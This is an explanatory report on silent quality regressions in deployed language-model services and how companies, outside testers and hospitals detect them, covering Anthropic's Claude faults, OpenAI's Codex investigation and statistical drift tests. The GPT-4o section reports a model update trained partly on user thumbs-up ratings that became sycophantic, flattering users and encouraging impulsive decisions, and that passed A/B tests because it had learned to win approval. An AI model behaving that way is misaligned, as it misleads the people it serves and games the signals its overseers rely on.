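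Engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and rolled back its new code on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users had reported problems consistent with the fault. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code too. They also found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been, so they switched to it despite a small loss of efficiency.

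### Why Anthropic's checks missed the 2025 faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system by hand, and deployed changes to a small group of users. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting. It ran them regularly, but not continuously on production systems, so they could easily miss a routing fault.

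Engineers also had trouble examining bad answers. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The complaints suggested several different causes because each fault had its own symptoms and affected different models at different rates. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody connected the two at first because the change seemed routine.

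Anthropic's understanding developed over several public updates. On 9 September, its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two resolved faults, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The full postmortem, published on 17 September, reported that 16% of requests were affected in the worst hour and that about 30% of Claude Code users were affected at least once. The "small percentage" may well have been accurate for the whole month, but it gave a poor idea of what users stuck on the wrong servers experienced.

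Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned tools to help engineers investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Anthropic, March to April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chip company AMD, who had written that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". This time, Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in the product built around the model. Developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

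The change that lasted longest was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. With the default on high, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March and explained why in a message in the program. When people complained, designers made the setting easier to find. Most users still kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

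In this case the tests did detect a decline, and the company decided the gain in speed was worth it. An average over many tasks may have been a poor basis for that decision. Lower effort worsens answers only slightly on simple requests and presumably more on hard ones, so people with hard problems are likely to notice the difference most.

The next change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also caches text that the servers have already processed, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. When a session is idle for long enough, the cache expires and the servers have to process the whole history again. InfoQ's report on the postmortem cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. A user with 900,000 tokens of history who took an hour's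 break could use up a significant part of their usage limit with the next message.

To reduce this cost, engineers wanted the program to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. The version they released on 26 March also deleted it at every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the program deleted even the reasoning behind that task. Claude kept working but, as Anthropic put it, "increasingly without memory of why". Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools.

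The bug also kept changing the text that the cache was supposed to match, so the servers had to process more of it from scratch. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. Operators can count cache misses without judging answer quality, so a monitor that tracked them by session type might have raised an alarm before anyone could prove the answers were worse.

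Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because few test sessions sit idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. They later had two of Anthropic's models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

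The last change was an instruction that limited Claude Code's text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Engineers added it because Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing individual lines of the instructions to measure the effect of each. On one test, the length limits lowered the results of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

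Anthropic did not publish the number of questions in that test or the results of the others. If engineers look at enough tests, one will show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, though both answered the same questions and may share weaknesses.

### How three changes looked like general inconsistency

A user's experience depended on their settings, habits and the date. The table shows which of the three changes could affect Claude Code users who had the latest version installed.

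| Type of user | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort | None | None | Length limits |
| Default effort, long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort and lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | None | Length limits |
| High effort, no long breaks | None | None | None | None | Length limits |
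| High effort, long breaks | None | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | None | Length limits |

On 1 April, one of these four users would have had no problem, and the other three would each have had a different one. The first could truthfully have told the others that nothing had changed. Two weeks later, all four would have had normal service, and a few days after that, all four would have had a new problem. Anyone who counted complaints by week would have found no single starting date to compare with the list of software changes.

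The public debate also lagged behind the faults. Fortune (2026) published its report on the backlash on 14 April, when none of the three changes was live for users with the latest version. It reported that Anthropic had suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at busy times, and that many users suspected the company of saving computing power at their expense. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand.

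Anthropic had issued a similar denial in 2025, and nothing in either postmortem contradicts it if "model" means the trained network. But the company chose a lower effort setting that it knew would make answers slightly worse, partly so that users' limits would last longer. To a Claude Code user, it makes little difference whether a worse answer comes from a weaker model or from the same model at a lower effort setting. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic's real motive for deleting old reasoning was to save money. The published evidence doesn't show whether this is true, because the deletion would have reduced both waiting times and costs if it had worked.

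After the investigation, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would test every change to the instructions on each model separately, and would gradually introduce any change that might affect intelligence, after a waiting period and broader tests.

### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its programming assistant, had a less clear result. Public complaints increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that neither the staff's own use of the product nor its main metrics showed any immediate sign of trouble. OpenAI still assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

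To narrow the search, the company moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn experimental code on for some users. It also improved the command for sending feedback. Engineers could now trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they began examining more than 100 reports a day.

OpenAI found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline, but it did find several smaller ones, starting with the hardware. The team trained statistical models to predict whether users kept coming back, hour by hour, from details such as the software version, the time of day and the type of chip. It also tested every type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. The data on returning users gave this some support, so OpenAI removed those machines. The direct tests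 are the stronger evidence, because people stop using a programming assistant for many reasons, including the end of the working day. Tibo did not report the size of the difference or how much traffic these machines had handled.

Codex also performed worse in long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and users were compacting more often over time. Some summaries were summaries of earlier ones. If each summary preserved 90% of the details that matter, a chain of three would preserve only about 73%. OpenAI changed the process to avoid such chains and added a warning about long conversations.

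Growing use of compaction could lower average quality even if the software never changed. Suppose Codex succeeds in 90% of sessions without compaction and 80% of sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 20%, overall success falls from 89% to 88%. That drop might not be noticeable on a dashboard, but a user whose projects have outgrown the context window would see failures double, from 10% to 20% of sessions.

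The team also found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, so that its output stays in a required format. The bug led the model into token sequences unlike those it was trained on, and it sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one case, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. This affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's corrupted output two months earlier had looked much the same, but a different fault caused it.

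Response times had also improved on average, but some users reported that tasks took much longer than expected. In a few of their sessions, the model had kept retrying a task, allowing more time for each attempt. Other users had seen the model fail to edit a file, then delete and recreate it, which can lose work if something interrupts the process.

Several suspected causes turned out to be harmless. The team compared the raw input that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. It tested the program's recent versions, two months of changes to the instructions, and the web search feature, and found no decline from any. Tibo also noted that users were connecting Codex to more outside tools, which made their set-ups more complex, while OpenAI mostly tested simple ones.

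It is uncertain whether these findings explain the complaints. Each fault was small or rare, and OpenAI did not estimate how many of the complaints they caused together. A week is also a short time to find an intermittent fault, since Anthropic's engineers needed longer to identify one caching bug. OpenAI responded by setting up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in actual use.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

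A change can also pass every overall test and still affect nearly every user. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

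OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update changed GPT-4o's *reinforcement learning*, the stage after initial training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

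Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. The new version also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who had it with those of users who had the old version. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to get good ratings.

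Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to support this, and the company released the model because users seemed to like it. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the release had been a mistake. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

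The change was not confined to one slice of traffic, so analyzing slices separately would not have helped. OpenAI had no measure of the quality that had declined, so a larger sample would only have strengthened the evidence that users liked the update. To fix this, OpenAI added a test for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of those problems is testers' judgment.

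### Changes to the system and changes in the world

The table below compares the eight faults and changes whose causes the companies clearly described. Durations run from the start of each change to its reversal.

| Change | Who could be affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% | 30 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | Some requests to three models | 3 to 8 days |
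| Claude: compiler fault | Some requests to at least one model | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Everyone on the default setting | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Sessions that had been idle for an hour | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limits | All users of three models | 4 days |
| Codex: switched languages | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not published |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Potentially all users of the model | About 5 days |

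Two of the broad changes ended within days, and most of the narrow ones took longer. This is consistent with broad changes shifting an average more than narrow ones do, but these are only eight selected cases, and other factors could also explain the difference. Anthropic found the harm from the length limits quickly because its engineers were already investigating complaints. Lower effort affected everyone on the default setting but lasted the longest of the three Claude Code changes, because the company had introduced it on purpose and at first defended it.

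In all eight cases, the company's own software or training was at fault, so a monitor that looks for drift in the inputs would have detected nothing. A company that finds a harmful software change can undo it, whereas an operator has to retrain or replace the model when the world has changed.

Only the Codex investigation also found changes in how people used the product. Their sessions contained longer chains of summaries, and they were using more tools. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of OpenAI's own changes, because OpenAI had introduced compaction, which produces the summaries and encouraged people to keep working in one long session.

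A gradual release can separate the effects of a change from drift in the world. If a company gives the change to a random tenth of its users, drift affects both groups equally, so any difference between them must come from the change or from chance. This works only if the company measures the right quality, as the GPT-4o test shows, and if the release lasts long enough for the fault to occur. The caching bug occurred only in sessions with an hour's break, and the misrouting became serious only when a later change increased it twentyfold.

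### Which new checks fit which faults

Both companies strengthened their monitoring after these episodes, mostly with checks suited to the faults that prompted them. Continuous tests on production systems are a good way to find misrouted requests, because test questions pass through the same routers as users' questions. These tests would probably not have found the caching bug, because a test program does not normally wait an hour between questions. That may be why the measures Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent the problems in 2026, when the faults were in Claude Code and the underlying service worked properly.

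A check for unexpected characters takes little compute and needs no labels. It would catch Thai letters in an English answer and probably Codex's switch to Korean. It would miss a wrong but fluent sentence, and it needs an exception for people who ask for a translation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted the practice of having employees use the public version, which removes the differences between what employees and customers see. But the staff of an AI company are hardly typical users, and most command-line sessions on the public version did not show the caching bug either.

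Interactions between changes are harder to guard against. Anthropic wrote that the length limits harmed answers in combination with other changes to the instructions, and OpenAI suspected that changes in the GPT-4o update had also combined to cause harm. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,024 total combinations, too many to test. Anthropic's method of removing one line at a time from the finished instructions is a reasonable compromise, since it tests each line alongside all the others. Ten lines require only ten comparisons, but the method can miss harm that either of two lines would cause alone, because removing one leaves the other in place.

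### What the companies left out

These reports come from companies that investigated, found a fault and chose to publish it. They leave out any faults that nobody noticed or that a company repaired quietly, so they show how silent failures can happen but not how often.

The published figures also have large gaps. Anthropic counted misrouted requests and affected users, while Tibo counted sessions, so the 0.8% and 0.25% figures are not comparable. Anthropic published no percentages for the 2026 faults. Neither company reported how often affected users received a wrong answer when they would otherwise have received a right one, so readers cannot calculate the harm.

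Outsiders have disputed parts of the 2026 account. A Reddit user cited by InfoQ reported that the instructions to be brief were still in place after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a program to counteract them and found that the output improved. InfoQ took this as confirmation of the company's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the same person designed the remedy and judged the results, and the program also countered several other model behaviors. Other users pointed out that Claude Code sends some tasks to the smaller Haiku model, which they could see only in detailed logs. In an automated process, a poor result can ruin several later steps before anyone looks, whereas a person in a conversation may notice and correct it.

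### How much complaints can reveal

Complaints played a part in all of these investigations, and Anthropic said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible. In a later case, a user discovered a slowdown in Codex. But complaints are a poor measure of quality. Willison remarked that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Someone who gives an assistant harder tasks as their trust in it grows will see more failures even if the model hasn't changed, and news of a decline prompts people to look for one.

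The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. Tibo noted that more people were using Codex, and more often. If one session in 10,000 leads to a complaint and usage doubles, complaints double even though the quality is the same. A company needs the number of complaints per session, and even that can rise without a drop in quality if a new feedback button makes it easier to complain.

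Comparing complaint rates between slices is more informative. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints a day, and 1% of its sessions run on one group of servers. If those servers are no worse than the rest, they should produce about one complaint a day, and the chance of five or more is roughly 0.4%. Five complaints in a day would be a good reason to test those servers. This works even if most complaints are unfounded, as long as the unfounded ones are spread evenly across the servers.

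The improved feedback command in Codex makes this kind of comparison possible because it links each complaint to the hardware that produced the answer. With 100 such groups of servers, the company should still expect a false alarm every two or three days, but running a short set of test questions on the suspected machines could rule out most of them.

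## What users and researchers can measure from outside

Only the company that runs a model knows which server produced which answer. A customer who suspects a decline can see the answers, the time each one took, the number of tokens used and, from some providers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. But customers can send the same request many times, so changes in what people ask cannot distort the results.

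### Status pages

The main figure on a provider's status page is usually availability, the share of requests that the service handled without an error, so a fluent wrong answer counts as a success.

The availability figure is also very coarse. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident page from 27 October, carries a standing notice that the company reports availability in aggregate "across all tiers, models and error types" and that individual customers' availability may vary. Suppose a model that receives 2% of all requests fails completely for 12 hours in a 30-day month, and nothing else fails. By the dilution formula, overall availability falls by 0.02 × 12/720, or about 0.03 percentage points, so the reported figure would still be 99.97%.

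Incident notices are more specific but rarely quantify the problem. Eight minutes after the October notice appeared, it listed three affected parts of the API, and OpenAI said it was checking how a potential issue affected users. In an earlier notice, OpenAI warned that "some users" of GPT-5.5 in Codex might see intermittent errors but did not say what share of users.

### Asking the same questions again

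The simplest outside test is to ask a model a fixed set of questions, then ask them again later. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They used seven kinds of tasks, including mathematics, programming and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at this.

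Critics replied that changed behavior is not the same as lost capability. The study partly supports them, because Chen and colleagues attribute some of the fall to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. If half the numbers in such a test are prime, a model that skips the reasoning and always answers "composite" scores 50%, even if it could have worked out the answers. A tester can check for this by rewording the request; if the old score returns, the model still has the ability. But software that depends on the old wording would perform worse until it was changed. The study is therefore good evidence that an update can break existing uses, but weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable.

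*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were also openly different. Comparing them therefore could not show whether a model changes while its name and version stay the same. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer by repeating questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month, so it could also detect changes made between official releases.

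Frequent testing of this kind is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a project called DailyBench that tested five language models four times a day on a standard set of questions. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. If the answers are too open-ended to mark automatically, the tester needs an LLM judge, and drift in the judge can also change the score.

### Comparing two sets of answers

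A tester can test whether a model has changed without grading its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. One set comes from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs, and the other comes from the API. To look for changes over time, the tester can use the API's earlier answers as the reference.

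The difficulty is that a language model can give an enormous number of different answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens, so nobody can estimate the probability of each. The test instead measures how similar answers are. In one version, the similarity k of two answers depends on how many positions have the same character or token in both. For reference answers a and a′ and API answers b and b′, the statistic is

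MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 24%. The statistic is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the statistic would be close to zero.

*You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to text that a model generates from a fixed set of prompts. The method can also detect a change in proportions when a service mixes text from several models, which is roughly what happens when some requests go to the wrong servers. The rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, needs only one answer per prompt from the API, which keeps API fees low. But it typically needs 100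 answers per prompt from a reference copy of the model, so the tester needs a model with downloadable weights.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the one token the model picks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them in a test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.

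The test cannot simply check whether the numbers are identical, because they vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Other requests in the same batch affect them, and successive requests may go to different chips. The tester therefore collects several replies from each period and averages every token's log probability. If āᵢ is the average for token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ the average in the second and m the number of tokens, the statistic is

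S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.60 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the replies from both periods, randomly splits them into two new groups and recalculates S, repeating this many times. If three of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.15, the p-value is 0.003.

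The researchers compared this method with two others on TinyChange, a benchmark they built. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, made by training the model a little further, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. Every test used ten replies to each prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one. AUC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. The yearly costs are for one reply to each prompt every hour, at the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1.

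| Method | Prompts | Tokens per test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 | 220,000 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 49,000 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 48 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores do not clearly separate the two, but log-probability tracking costs far less. It was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

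The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints (each a specific model at a specific provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes involved models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would be expected at the overall rate.

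Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not. However, the alarm was strict enough to miss smaller changes. S had to exceed 1.0, which typically required the tokens' probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.7, and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

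The method's main limit is access to log probabilities. Only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the cheapest version of the test there.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from the output alone. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply, and send them at a very low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's choice is. If the leading token's internal score is g higher than its rival's, and the other tokens are far behind, the model picks the leading token at temperature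 T with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

With an exact tie, g is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises g to 0.05, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time at T = 0.01. On an ordinary prompt, where g might be 2, the model would give the same reply before and after that change. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes ever more sensitive to nearly any small change, while a prompt with a single leading token becomes useless for detecting such changes.

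To find border inputs, the tester sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. For most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then takes few requests. If a prompt used to get two replies equally often, an unchanged API would return the same reply ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so ten one-token replies can be good evidence of a change.

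In tests on TinyChange, the method performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. The researchers also ran it on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers.

New chips, a different compiler or a rewritten system prompt can trigger such a sensitive test, whether answers get worse, get better or stay equally good. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore propose their own test as a cheap first check for deciding when a fuller investigation is worthwhile.

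### The Codex slowdown that a user traced

API tests cover only the model and the servers, but a fault can also be in the software on a customer's own computer. Fitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* how he traced such a fault in Codex.

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's engineers added a security step that ran whenever Codex started. It deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that programs read. These included LD_LIBRARY_PATH and its Mac equivalent, which tell programs where to find shared code libraries. Version 0.43.0, the first with this step, came out the next day.

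For most users it made no difference. But some people had installed fast mathematical libraries or graphics-chip software in places that only these variables recorded. Programs that Codex ran for them could not find the fast library and often used a slow one without reporting an error. In Fitch's test of linear algebra software, a calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71, about 11 times as long. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on graphics chips, but does not describe how he measured them.

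The fault was hard to see from inside Codex because the deletion happened before the program's logging began. OpenAI had also switched the step off in debug builds, the versions developers use to look for faults. A user could easily check for the deletion from outside by printing the variable both in an ordinary terminal and through Codex, then comparing the results.

Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first affected release. OpenAI's records support the main points of his account. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI wrote that the missing variables had caused "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked him for the investigation. According to the note accompanying the fix, engineers had added the security step because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known threat. The note also cites a lower-numbered report,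 so someone had evidently raised the matter before Fitch.

His account goes too far in presenting the fault as the cause that Tibo's October investigation of Codex missed. Complaints had already increased around 15 September, two weeks before the faulty code existed, so the fault cannot explain the earliest ones, though it may well explain some of the later ones. OpenAI's October tests covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including the first faulty ones, and found no decline, presumably because the test machines did not depend on the deleted variables.

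Fitch could find the cause because the Codex program's code and change history are public. If the fault had been on OpenAI's servers, he could have measured the slowdown but only guessed at the cause.

### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

Customers can detect unusual patterns in a model's behavior without access to the servers, as a report from June 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning models use internal reasoning tokens before they answer, and Codex records how many. In *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* (2026), an issue posted in Codex's public code repository, a user called vguptaa45 reported that GPT-5.5 used exactly 516 reasoning tokens suspiciously often, with further clusters around 1,034 and 1,552. These numbers are spaced 518 apart. Variation in task difficulty is unlikely to produce such even spacing, so the cause is probably a fixed step in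 the model's software or in how the tokens are counted.

According to *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), a blog post about the report, the user examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and found 3,363 with exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The post puts the rate at 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2. The 44% is hard to interpret because 3,363 is less than 1% of all the responses. Either GPT-5.5 produced no more than about 7,600 of the 390,195 responses, or the percentage refers to a subset, such as responses with at least 516 reasoning tokens.

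The post also treats the monthly figures as a worsening trend. The rate rose from 4.25% in April to 53.30% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, so the jump could reflect the user's switch to the new model, even if no single model became worse.

The best evidence of harm is a small experiment by another user, who gave the model the same hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at exactly 516 reasoning tokens were all wrong, and the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 were all right. If reasoning length were unrelated to success, the chance of the four failures falling on exactly those four attempts would be 1 in 210. The average was about 4,400 tokens, which was not close to the length of any attempt, so a monitor that tracked only the average would not have revealed the two groups.

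This experiment covers a single problem and does not show why the model stopped. The software might have cut the reasoning short, or the model might have misjudged the problem as easy. Some users gave anecdotal reports that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the request restored the longer reasoning, which would fit a misjudgment. vguptaa45 did not claim to have proved hidden truncation. According to the blog post, OpenAI had published no official conclusion about the cause as of 9 July 2026.

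### What outside tests miss

Rare faults are the hardest to find from outside. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester who sent one independent request an hour would have had an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server on any given day. Even when the fault peaked at 16% of requests, averaging would have hidden much of the effect. If the wrong servers had shifted every log probability by 1, the average would have moved by 0.16, far below the limit of 1.0 in the live monitoring experiment.

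The same experiment could miss slow changes because it compared each day with the day before. If a provider moves 5% of its servers to new software every day for 20 days, each comparison shows only a twentieth of the total change. Keeping the first week's replies as a permanent reference solves this problem without extra queries.

A tester also sees only the service their own account receives. Anthropic's routing fault hardly affected customers on Amazon's platform, so someone testing there would almost certainly have found nothing. What a tester sees may also depend on their subscription tier and region. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompts and keep answering them as before, though Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

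Public tests also differ from how customers use the model. A one-letter prompt cannot reveal a fault in long conversations, and the first token of an answer is unlikely to change if the provider only makes answers shorter. The three changes that harmed Claude Code in 2026 left the API untouched, so an API test would not have detected them.

Customers can cover part of this gap by saving requests from their own work, along with checked answers, and rerunning them through the same account and software. Suppose a customer has 200 such requests and 5% of the scores flip between two runs. The formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of √(0.05/200), or 1.6 percentage points, for the change in accuracy, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4 points. Detecting a one-point fall would take about 3,100 requests, more than most customers could check by hand.

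## What operators monitor and how silent failures are discovered

Company investigations and outside tests can reveal many silent failures, but only if somebody decides to do them. In many deployments, it is unclear whose job that is. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI. Laws exist, but hospitals and suppliers don't always settle who must monitor and correct a system.

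### What hospitals check after launch

Most of the evidence on hospital practice comes from reviews of published projects, which count what project teams reported. The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 26 November 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch.

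The post does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. The post's title also overstates this evidence, because a study may not mention oversight that existed, and a hospital's data team may monitor a model without involving clinicians. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding no such mechanism in them would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having one.

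Involving clinicians would not reveal every decline. Evans (2026) warns that health professionals may trust an inaccurate prediction if the accompanying explanation seems satisfactory.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examines two AI deployments in the NHS, Britain's public health service. When they went live or began their pilots, work on data governance and procurement was more complete than staff preparation, local validation, and rules for monitoring or stopping the system. A hospital that skips local validation has no baseline of its own, so it cannot measure a later decline in performance. The researchers did not test whether independent raters would give the same completeness scores.

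Hospitals also mean different things by monitoring. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes an implementation in which monitoring included documenting the limits of the system's use, clarifying which units were responsible and making adjustments after feedback. These steps are useful, but none of them measures accuracy. If the only survey question were "Do you monitor your AI systems?", this institution could give the same answer as one that tests its systems on every patient group each quarter.

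*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests tracking calibration, how often doctors override the system, and performance by patient group and type of equipment, as well as overall accuracy. But research on specific monitoring methods is sparse and heterogeneous, according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024).

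Published research often lacks baseline figures for individual groups too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and most of the studies had small, homogeneous groups of patients and few subgroup analyses. Manufacturers may have unpublished test results, but hospitals cannot compare their own figures with those results unless the manufacturers share them.

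Much of the evidence on AI agents is anecdotal. In a webinar described in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), practitioners discussed silent failures and drift and argued for continuous evaluation. Their discussion shows what engineers worry about, but not how many teams measure these problems.

### Silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a much more detailed record of a single system, a personal assistant that Wu built and runs on one Mac. The assistant uses several language models, performs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results through messaging apps. It has more than 4,000 automated tests and 827 rule checks. Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all indicators looked normal, and ended in a full written analysis.

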